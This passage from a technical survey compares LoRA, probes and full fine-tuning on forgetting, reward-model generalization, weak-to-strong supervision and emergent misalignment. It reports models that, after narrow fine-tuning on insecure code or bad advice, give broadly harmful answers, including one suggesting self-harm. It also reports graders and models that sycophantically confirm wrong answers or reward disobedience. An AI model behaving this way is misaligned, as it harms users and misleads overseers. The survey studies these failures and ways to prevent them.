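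Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the intruders cause forgetting by reducing the intruders' singular values after training. The loss on pretraining text fell considerably, while accuracy on the new task fell only slightly. Reducing other singular values did not have this effect. When they fine-tuned a model on several tasks in turn, the intruders accumulated, and models trained with LoRA tended to forget the earlier tasks more than fully fine-tuned models did. A developer who plans repeated rounds of fine-tuning therefore can't rely on results from a single round.

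Li and colleagues tried a coarser intervention, restoring the pretrained directions for roughly the strongest third of each matrix's components. For all six methods, this reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring the middle or weakest third. How much it hurt performance on the new task depended on the model. With LoRA, accuracy on mathematics fell by 1 percentage point in Qwen and by about 27 in Llama. The strongest components therefore seem to matter for forgetting in general, but restoring their pretrained directions can also undo some of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

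Models with different weights can behave the same way. If training stays close to the linearized model, LoRA on every matrix and full fine-tuning should give nearly the same outputs, even though their weight changes have different ranks. The forgetting scores show that their outputs did differ on pretraining text, but they don't measure whether the outputs also differ on new kinds of input for the trained task. If two graders agreed with the rater on every training question and only one had intruder dimensions, a developer could not tell from the spectra alone which of them, if either, grades answers by whether they are true.

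### Old abilities and new lessons

Shuttleworth and colleagues describe forgetting as a change in "out of distribution performance". This is accurate in that pretraining text differs from the fine-tuning data. But the phrase could also refer to how well a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to unfamiliar cases, which the tests of old abilities in these comparisons don't measure.

The new-task scores aren't much evidence about it either. The mathematical instruction dataset, MetaMathQA, consists of rewritten training questions from GSM8K and MATH, so the GSM8K test questions closely resemble the training data. The training answers were also meant to be correct, and no test question gives credit for an answer that merely looks right. Thinking Machines Lab's loss curves likewise measure how well LoRA fits data like its training data.

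In the toy grader with two weights, only the new scoring head trains, so the pretrained network forgets nothing whether the developer trains w₁, w₂ or both. But the convincing falsehood scores 0, 1 or one half, respectively. All three graders would sit at the same point on a learning-forgetting plot. Lowering the learning rate would not change these scores as long as training converges.

Retention still affects the grader indirectly. If fine-tuning on a few thousand verdicts damaged the model's knowledge of history, the grader could no longer detect false answers about history, whatever it had learned to reward. Retaining that knowledge makes a truthful grader possible but doesn't favor it over the approval grader.

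A matched comparison could address the question directly. The experimenter would train the grader on the rater's verdicts with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, sweep the learning rate for each, and select runs from both methods that agree with the rater equally well. The experimenter would then compare how those runs grade false answers that the rater would have approved.

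## Tests of whether supervision carries over to cases that are hard to judge

A rater who marks short history answers without mistakes may be unable to tell whether a long computer program is secure. Developers most want help with cases that are hard to judge, but they can only get reliable labels for the easy ones. One approach is to train a model on the easy cases and hope that it applies the intended standard to the hard ones. However, other standards may fit the easy cases equally well.

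Researchers can't score a model on questions that nobody can answer, so they use similar situations where they know the answers. They train on a source dataset, where the intended rule and some other rule agree, and test on a target dataset, where the two rules disagree. In one test, the source consists of ordinary instructions, each with a good response and a bad one, and the target consists of science questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The model will prefer the wrong answer if it learned to reward following instructions, and the right answer if it learned to reward accuracy.

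### Reward models on 69 distribution shifts

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets and turned 15 of the most difficult into a benchmark called GENIES. They compare it to a wind tunnel, where engineers test aircraft parts before flight. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA-30B. They replaced its output layer with one that gives a single score, as in the grader, and trained it on about 650 examples to give the better of two responses the higher score.

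Most of the pairs involve a large change of subject, difficulty, language or format, and LoRA training often generalized well on these. For example, a model trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to 84% of American history questions. The remaining pairs test whether a model has learned a particular wrong rule, such as preferring shorter responses or responses that sound human, and LoRA training often failed on these. Models trained on ordinary instructions frequently preferred a disobedient response if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. After training on abstract pattern puzzles, a model was right on only 13.2% of trick questions that tempt people into an intuitive mistake, compared with 36.8% for the original model. A model trained on questions from that set got them all right.

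Clymer and colleagues found a pattern in these failures. The original model has a simple way of choosing between responses, which is to pick the one with the higher average log probability per token:

L(r) = (1/|r|) · Σ log P(t), summed over the tokens t in response r

On the target datasets, the LoRA-trained models chose the more probable response 70% of the time and the correct one only 66% of the time. This is surprising because the new output layer starts from random values and has no built-in preference for probable text. The models might have learned probability as a shortcut from the source data, where probable responses were usually correct, but the shortcut's accuracy on a source dataset only weakly predicted how often the trained model repeated the shortcut's mistakes on the target. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training tends to pick up features that are common in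 pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

If they are right, pretraining partly determines which rule a reward model learns, and freezing most of the network would leave that influence in place. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models generalized better across large changes of subject or format but not, on average, on the pairs that test for a wrong rule.

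### Differential elicitation

Raw accuracy on a target dataset can mislead in two ways. The original model may already do well there, or the task may be beyond the model whatever the training. Clymer and colleagues correct for both with a measure they call differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the target after training on the source. Z is the accuracy of the original model, choosing by log probability. T estimates what the model is capable of, and is the best accuracy any of their methods reached after training on target data. (If the target data contained a giveaway, such as a phrase found in every correct response, they measured T on a version without it.)

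Suppose a reward model scores 54% on the target, the original model scores 45%, and training on target data gives 90%. Then DE = (54 − 45)/90 = 10%. Perfect generalization would give (90 − 45)/90 = 50%, and random choice would give (50 − 45)/90, or about 6%. A positive DE can therefore be close to chance, so it is important to compare each method with random choice.

The comparison on the 15 benchmark pairs included LoRA, prompt tuning and mass mean shift, which computes a direction from the frozen model's activations. For each attention head, mass mean shift averages the last-token activations over the preferred responses and subtracts the average over the other responses. Tan and colleagues computed steering vectors in a similar way, but mass mean shift uses the direction to classify responses rather than to change them. It keeps the 48 heads that best separate good from bad responses in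 the source data. To judge a new pair of responses, it checks whether the difference between their activations points, on average, in the same direction as the stored differences.

The middle column below gives accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's target datasets, when each method was trained and tested on the same kind of data. The last column gives differential elicitation (ceiling about 48%) after training on the source data.

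| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Original model | 55% | 0% |
| Random choice | 50% | −1% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |

LoRA had the highest in-distribution accuracy but generalized only slightly better than chance. Its 5-point lead over random choice corresponds to roughly 5 points of accuracy, because T was near 1 for most targets. Prompt tuning did no better than chance. Clymer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Lester and colleagues that prompt tuning is less invasive than full fine-tuning and so less likely to damage the pretrained network's representations. Even if this is true, keeping the representations intact was not enough to make the reward model use the right ones.

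### How much the comparison supports reading directions from activations

Mass mean shift did best, but its lead over LoRA is less impressive pair by pair. Nearly two thirds of it comes from a single pair, in which the better response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target. Mass mean shift scored 63% there and LoRA 0%. Random choice scored 52%, so LoRA must have gone on choosing the shorter response almost every time, while mass mean shift did somewhat better than a coin. Over the other 14 pairs, the averages are about 11% for mass mean shift and 9% for LoRA. (The paper's scores for individual pairs average a few points more than its summary figures, but the gap between the two methods is similar.)

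Clymer and colleagues also put LoRA at a disadvantage by choosing the 15 pairs partly because standard fine-tuning generalized badly on them. LoRA and mass mean shift both averaged 7% across all the large changes of subject and format. On the pairs that test for a wrong rule, mass mean shift averaged 14%, LoRA 9% and random choice 8%.

No method won on every pair, and mass mean shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15. One of these pairs tests on instructions to answer incorrectly. Random choice scored 36% on it, but mass mean shift scored −8% and LoRA −9%, so both usually preferred accurate answers to obedient ones. Another tests on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Of the 15 pairs, it is the closest to the grader's problem with convincing falsehoods. LoRA scored 25% on it (roughly 64% accuracy) and mass mean shift 15% (roughly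 55%). A developer who chose mass mean shift for its higher average would have done worse on the questions most like the ones a grader is for.

The training data could matter more than the training method. On a test of sycophancy, LoRA training reached about 42% accuracy with general instructions and 94% with pattern puzzles, although puzzles are unlikely to teach a model not to flatter people. Clymer and colleagues note that the preferred responses in their sycophancy datasets often share the same words, so a reward model that happens to rate those words higher or lower could get a very high or very low accuracy.

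The experiment can't isolate the effect of the trainable region. Prompt tuning and LoRA minimize a loss by gradient descent, while mass mean shift subtracts averages and then selects heads, so the methods differ in how they learn as well as in what they change. Clymer and colleagues didn't compare them with full fine-tuning, and they searched for a good learning rate for prompt tuning but took LoRA's from earlier work. The results do rule out the idea that training few parameters is enough to make a model learn the intended rule.

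These results also come from classifiers built on a model that is now old. Using a reward model to train another model is a harder test of generalization, because training will push the other model towards any responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Clymer and colleagues point out that such a reward model would have to generalize well in the worst case, not only on average.

### Correct labels for easy questions only

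In a gentler version of the problem, every training label is correct and only the difficulty changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly on Llama-2-70B. They sorted questions in school science, university subjects, trivia and arithmetic by measures such as grade level and number of reasoning steps. Then they compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, always testing on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provides:

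supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions before training, 58% after training on easy data, and 60% after training on hard data, then easy data provide 80% of the improvement that hard data do.

Hase and colleagues tested whether models supervised on easy questions could answer hard ones. They used a linear probe, LoRA on a compressed copy of the model, and examples placed in the prompt without training. They trained the probe and LoRA on only 160 examples, to keep enough hard questions for testing. Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data gave over an unsupervised baseline. LoRA stayed in that range on three of the four question sets and did worse on arithmetic. Overall, the results depended little on whether the model's weights changed.

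Easy data could be the better choice when hard questions are mislabeled more often. With a linear probe, training on easy questions with 10% wrong labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong labels. But the benefit of easy data shrank when the difference in difficulty became very large. On university questions, prompt examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

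Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy examples may lead the model to answer according to a representation of truth, which would apply at any level of difficulty. But in their data the correct answer to a hard question is also the answer an expert would give, so a model that predicts what an expert would say can score as well as one that reports what is true. They also could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, and they caution that the findings may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle.

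*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports a less encouraging result for chess. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-family models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones, rated at least 2,000 on the scale used for human players, they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. This doesn't show that full fine-tuning generalizes worse than a probe or LoRA, because the task, models and baseline differed from those in the probe and LoRA tests.

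### Labels from a weaker model

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues let the training labels be wrong, as a real rater's would be. A small model stands in for the human. The researchers fine-tune it on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They measure how far the larger model gets beyond its teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

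The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

With ordinary full fine-tuning, students usually beat their teachers. On 22 language-understanding tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, which are closest to the grader, usually recovered only about 10%.

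#### Probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Training only a head on a frozen network can also produce a student better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs, then trained a linear probe on those labels using a modern network that had itself never trained on labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the probe 64.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered about 41% of the gap between AlexNet and that probe. On the language tasks, too, probes behaved much like full fine-tuning, though with lower accuracy.

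Restricting training to the head lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. Much of the networks' information about these tasks was inaccessible to a linear head.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on the weak teacher's labels before training a new linear head on correct ones. This gave 78% accuracy, closing 60% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the final activations, although the model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than 78%. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers that relied on backgrounds. Freezing the network from the start would have prevented this improvement in the activations, but getting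 the benefit still required correct labels for the final head.

Burns and colleagues made the most direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning under flawed supervision, though only briefly. They tried LoRA at several ranks, hoping it would stop the student from copying its teacher's mistakes, and found no improvement. Training the head before the whole network, which had worked well for Kumar and colleagues, didn't help either. These experiments were preliminary and reported without figures, and the researchers warn that better tuning might change the outcome. They also note that their students were rather bad at imitating their teachers, so a restriction may have had little copying to prevent.

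#### Mistakes that are easy to copy

The students' difficulty in copying their teachers mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues designed the student so that it could copy the teacher perfectly. They took a frozen network's activations on science questions and trained the teacher as a linear probe on only some of the entries. The student was a linear probe on all of them, so with the right weights it could match the teacher exactly. This time the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher and reproduced many of its mistakes.

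The researchers then replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out because no feature of the question predicts them. The teacher's real mistakes can be predicted from the activations, so a linear head can learn them as easily as anything else.

Burns and colleagues got the same result on the language tasks when they added the teacher's label to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

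Training only a small part of a model does not necessarily prevent imitation. In the probe experiment, the student learned its supervisor's mistakes even though only a linear head was trained. A restriction can prevent imitation only if the trainable part cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, or if they are harder to fit than the truth. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be much better at predicting human judgments than their students were at predicting small models, so their main results may be too optimistic.

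Later research on weak-to-strong generalization examines the student's representations more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes synthetic experiments that fix both models' representations, with the student's closer to ideal than the teacher's. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student starts from random weights, so there are no pretrained features for a restriction to protect. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) trains linear probes on every layer at successive stages of pretraining to measure when the correct labels become linearly readable. These experiments address why a student can surpass its teacher, rather than which of its parameters a developer should train. The comparisons of probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning described above all use language models from 2024 or earlier, and newer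 models might behave differently.

### Adding a few reliable labels

Developers can often afford careful labels for at least some hard cases. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones. They trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. In the table, a correct label costs 1 unit and a weak label costs 0.1 units. The results are averages over three question-answering tasks.

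| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, and buying only correct labels worked best with a large one. In between, a mixture did better than either. At a fixed budget, adding a couple of examples to the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 points. It hardly mattered whether the labels in the prompt were correct, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama only with LoRA, so their results don't show whether training different parameters would require fewer correct labels.

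Clymer and colleagues replaced some source examples with target examples. For most of the pairs they tested, including one on sycophancy, 6 target examples out of 650 were enough to completely change how the reward model generalized. Similarly, one correctly labeled falsehood is enough to break the tie in the toy grader.

The shift from short to long responses was an exception. The reward model kept preferring short responses even when a tenth of its training examples contradicted that preference. Its training loss still fell almost to zero, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it memorized the contradicting examples without changing its general preference. Training fewer parameters might leave less room to memorize and so increase the effect of each corrected label, but they ran this experiment only with LoRA.

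## Experiments with narrowly harmful training data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on ordinary coding requests paired with code that contained security holes. The examples never mentioned the holes or stated a harmful intent. The models learned to write insecure code, but some also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues found it in roughly 20% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for code, according to *Transplanting, Inverting, and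 Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026).

Such training data is equally consistent with a narrow lesson, to put security holes in code, and a broad one, to harm the user whenever possible. A model that learned the narrow lesson would complete coding requests the same way as one that learned the broad lesson, but would answer almost everything else differently. Harmful answers are usually easy to recognize, unlike the grader's convincing falsehoods, so almost any ordinary question can show which lesson a model has learned. Researchers can therefore train different regions of a model on the same examples and measure how far each version has learned the broad lesson.

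### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure completions from the original study and, as a control, on 6,000 secure completions of similar requests. They trained the base model and the chat model each in two ways, with rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer and with full fine-tuning. Each trained model answered each of eight open-ended questions 100 times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of a sample of 678 answers.

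After training on insecure code, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.06%. The difference held across four random seeds. With other learning rates and up to three passes through the data, at most 1.6% of the fully fine-tuned model's coherent prose answers were misaligned.

Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which could hide a harmful disposition. To check for this, Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned Coder model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned.

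They also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA at four ranks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

On this model and this data, training fewer parameters made the model more likely to learn the broad lesson. Each row comes from a single training run, and the rank-32 rate of 5.1% is well above the 3.4% in the main comparison. The differences between neighboring ranks may therefore be partly noise. The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by sampling noise in the answers, but nobody repeated the runs at those two ranks.

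The methods were not matched on how well they taught the narrow task. The rate of insecure code was 1.4% at rank 1 and about 11% after full fine-tuning. This measure is doubtful, because full fine-tuning on *secure* code still produced insecure code at a rate of 9.7%. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the fully fine-tuned model did not pick up broader harmful behavior than that it learned to write insecure code.

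### A shortcut through an existing persona

Several earlier studies had found directions in a model's activations that correspond to a malicious persona. Drake and Eberstadt computed such a direction from the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it to another model with the same pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing a model's own persona direction after training on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. These results suggest that the direction has some causal influence on the behavior but doesn't account for all of it.

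They propose that low-rank training strengthens this direction as a shortcut. Insecure code takes many forms, such as database queries that let attackers inject commands and files that anyone can read. A rank-1 update can add multiples of only one vector to the output of each matrix, which makes it hard to learn a separate change for every form. But if the pretrained model already has a direction that makes all kinds of harmful output more likely, strengthening it lowers the training loss on every example at once, and also affects answers about other subjects. A higher-rank or full update can make changes specific to code, and once training has made those, strengthening the direction no longer helps reduce the loss.

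The activations fit this account. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the persona direction and the average shift in activations that training caused. It was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Before training, moving the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004. The fully fine-tuned model also showed no misaligned phase during training, as its misalignment rate was at most 0.75% at all eight points tested.

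Other measurements fit less well. Moving towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, so most of the benefit is unrelated to security holes. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the persona about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, so that movement seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model rather than evidence of a narrow solution. Even with a cosine of 0.17, only about 3% of the squared shift lies along the persona direction.

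"Limited capacity" can't just mean too few trainable parameters, either. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of this model trains about 8 million parameters, while training only 13 was enough to improve Qwen's performance in mathematics. The restriction on the form of the update must matter, or the path that training takes under that restriction.

One rival explanation is the size of the update. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that models become broadly misaligned because this requires a smaller change to the parameters than learning only the narrow behavior. If size were the whole explanation, penalizing large changes during full fine-tuning should push the model towards broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training on insecure code, with one run per setting. The strongest penalty reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, but the rate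 of misaligned answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.1%.

All four versions of the chat model, trained on secure or insecure code with either method, moved back towards the base model in nearly the same direction, but only LoRA on insecure code made the model noticeably misaligned. This is evidence against the idea that the misalignment comes from the model forgetting its safety training during fine-tuning.

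### Where the rank effect disappears

Drake and Eberstadt found no peak in misalignment at low rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. In Gemma-2-27B, training on insecure code roughly doubled the rate of insecure code, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance (p = 0.055). They note that OpenAI researchers had misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code, the combination that left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but they could not measure this.

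The kind of harmful data mattered even more. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning on four harmful datasets, averaged over the base and chat models. A separate rating measured how openly harmful each dataset's completions were.

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
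| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on good medical advice led to misaligned answers only about 1% of the time, so the medical subject matter did not cause the misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also misaligned the 7-billion-parameter model, which gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time. Training every parameter would therefore not protect against misalignment from bad medical data, despite what the insecure-code result might suggest.

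Drake and Eberstadt propose that training on bad medical advice brings a model close to broad misalignment whatever the method, while training on insecure code does so only when the update is too constrained to do anything else. Their direct measure of how close the model comes separated the two datasets only weakly. They rely instead on how much the persona direction still affects the training loss after full fine-tuning, which put the four datasets in the right order. This is limited evidence for a general rule, since it comes from four datasets in one model family, with one training run for most conditions. The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on insecure code used several seeds, but the experiments with different ranks, the table above and the size penalty did not.

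### Other experiments on rank, layer and model size

Turner and colleagues (2025) had already shown that training a very small part of a model is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They built "model organisms", small test cases that take little compute, using bad advice on medicine, finance and sports instead of insecure code. According to Kaczér and colleagues, researchers in this line of work misaligned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. Turner and colleagues also got the effect from full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so neither training very few parameters nor training all of them protected models against openly bad advice.

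In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found that training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice misaligned it, both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the targeted matrices. Drake and Eberstadt had found almost no misalignment at any rank in a model of the same size and family, so the difference probably comes from the data. The two setups in the financial experiment also differed in learning rate and scaling constant, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

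Results for the 7-billion-parameter model conflict more directly. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and 4.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.3% after training on secure code. Drake and Eberstadt had found no more than about 2% at this size. Kaczér and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and a different judge, and they trained each model only once. The apparent lack of an effect in small models may therefore depend on training settings. At 32 billion parameters, the two teams' rates for insecure code were close, at 4.2% and 3.4%.

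Kaczér and colleagues also tested LoRA on bad medical advice at 32 billion parameters, a combination whose result Drake and Eberstadt had only predicted. It led to misaligned answers 35% of the time. This can't be compared closely with the 22% for full fine-tuning because the datasets and judges differed, but it fits the prediction that such data cause broad misalignment under either method.

The amount of training can also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping early could often prevent it. This doesn't easily explain the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, where the fully fine-tuned model picked up the narrow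 habit early and stayed almost free of misalignment through three passes over the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They used only LoRA and say they would like to test full fine-tuning.

There is less evidence about layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes adding harmful steering vectors to different layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model. It reports the most misalignment from adding them to layers 22 to 25, and almost none from adding them only to layers 24 and 25. Training only the late layers could have a different result, because gradient descent could find another direction or make a larger change.

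#### Whether there is one persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a misalignment direction from a copy of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This made the second copy *more* misaligned. If there were a single misaligned persona, removing its direction should have reduced misalignment regardless of which data had caused it. The two copies' own directions had a cosine of about −0.04. Using a different measure, Drake and Eberstadt found a modest overlap of 0.27 between the code and medical directions in Qwen2.5, and they too describe several partly related directions rather than one.

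Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. These changes cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Format may therefore explain some of the difference between insecure code and medical advice. They could also predict which test questions would get harmful answers by comparing activations before fine-tuning. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm).

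Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar pattern with LoRA on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training on harmful tutoring, for example, a model was more likely to give harmful tutoring on another subject than to do a different task harmfully on the same subject. Harmful behavior thus generalizes more in some directions than in others, and a low rate of harmful answers on eight questions doesn't rule out a high rate on questions more like the training data.

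### Controls that leave the trainable region alone

When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, 4.75% of its answers were misaligned. Raising the rank to 64 reduced this to 1.3%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 0.3%, but full fine-tuning took eight H100 processors, while LoRA ran on a single smaller one. Drake and Eberstadt also kept rank-32 LoRA and changed the training in other ways. A different training prompt reduced misaligned answers to zero, and removing the persona direction during training reduced them to 1.6%. Each result comes from one run, but they suggest that controls that need less compute can do about as well as training more parameters.

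Kaczér and colleagues compared several such controls, all with rank-32 LoRA, on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers averaged over the four datasets. A good control lowers the rate on general questions but leaves the rate on the trained subject unchanged, because the examples were meant to teach misaligned answers on that subject.

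| Control during training | General questions, 7B | General questions, 32B | Trained subject, 7B | Trained subject, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 35.7 | 44.4 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 1.6 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 5% harmless data, random | 2.2 | 5.2 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| 5% harmless data, selected | 1.0 | 4.5 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Prompt asking for bad behavior | 11.5 | 4.5 | 34.6 | 31.7 |
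| Adding a persona vector | 0.8 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 13.1 |

#### Penalties for diverging from the original model

Developers can fine-tune a model with the same KL penalty that they use when training on a grader's scores. For the result in the table, Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples themselves. This prevented most of the broad misalignment but also roughly halved the narrow behavior, because the method penalizes all changes alike.

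How much the penalty impairs learning depends on how unusual the new task is. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide swap meanings. Models scored 30% to 38% on its three versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, which is also unfamiliar to the model, the scores were 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

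Applying the penalty to other data avoids some of this conflict. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice while penalizing divergence on about 300 examples of good behavior. This penalty let the model's medical answers change freely but discouraged changes elsewhere. It gave a better trade-off than the more elaborate methods they tried, including one that trains separate, orthogonal LoRA updates for the task and the alignment data.

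A penalty on activations instead of outputs had almost no effect. Kaczér and colleagues penalized changes to the residual stream at every fifth layer, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average rate stayed at 18.8%. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment returns after a little further training without the KL penalty. Penalizing changes to outputs is harder for a grader, because a new scoring head has no original scores to stay close to.

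#### Mixing in harmless data

Mixing harmless examples into the training data raises the loss of any solution that handles those examples badly, but it doesn't limit how the model changes. Kaczér and colleagues added about 270 examples to a training set of 5,400. Randomly chosen examples reduced misalignment considerably but sometimes made answers less coherent. Results were better when they left out refusals and selected examples to which already misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This preserved the narrow behavior and required about 5% more training, plus a one-time scoring of the candidate examples.

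Azarbal and colleagues were less successful with a similar number of examples. Their model learned to behave well on examples like those it had seen, but not in general, and giving the examples more weight hurt performance on the medical task. The examples came from a dataset with only 221 distinct samples, and a more varied dataset worked better.

In another experiment they trained Gemma-2B to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the data proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and their answers were always right. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. The data was consistent with agreeing only with correct answers and with agreeing with every answer, much as the rater's verdicts don't distinguish what is true from what the rater approves of. Examples of the model correcting users stopped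 it from confirming wrong divisors only when those corrections were about divisors. If a grader behaved the same way, relabeling the falsehoods about history that the developer had caught might do little to improve how it scores answers about medicine.

#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behavior during training and leaving that request out afterwards. With a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model is already likely to give harmful answers, so fitting the training data requires less of a general shift towards harmful behavior. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief, using prompts that asked for brevity. When tested without those prompts, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally, but hardly briefer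 than before training.

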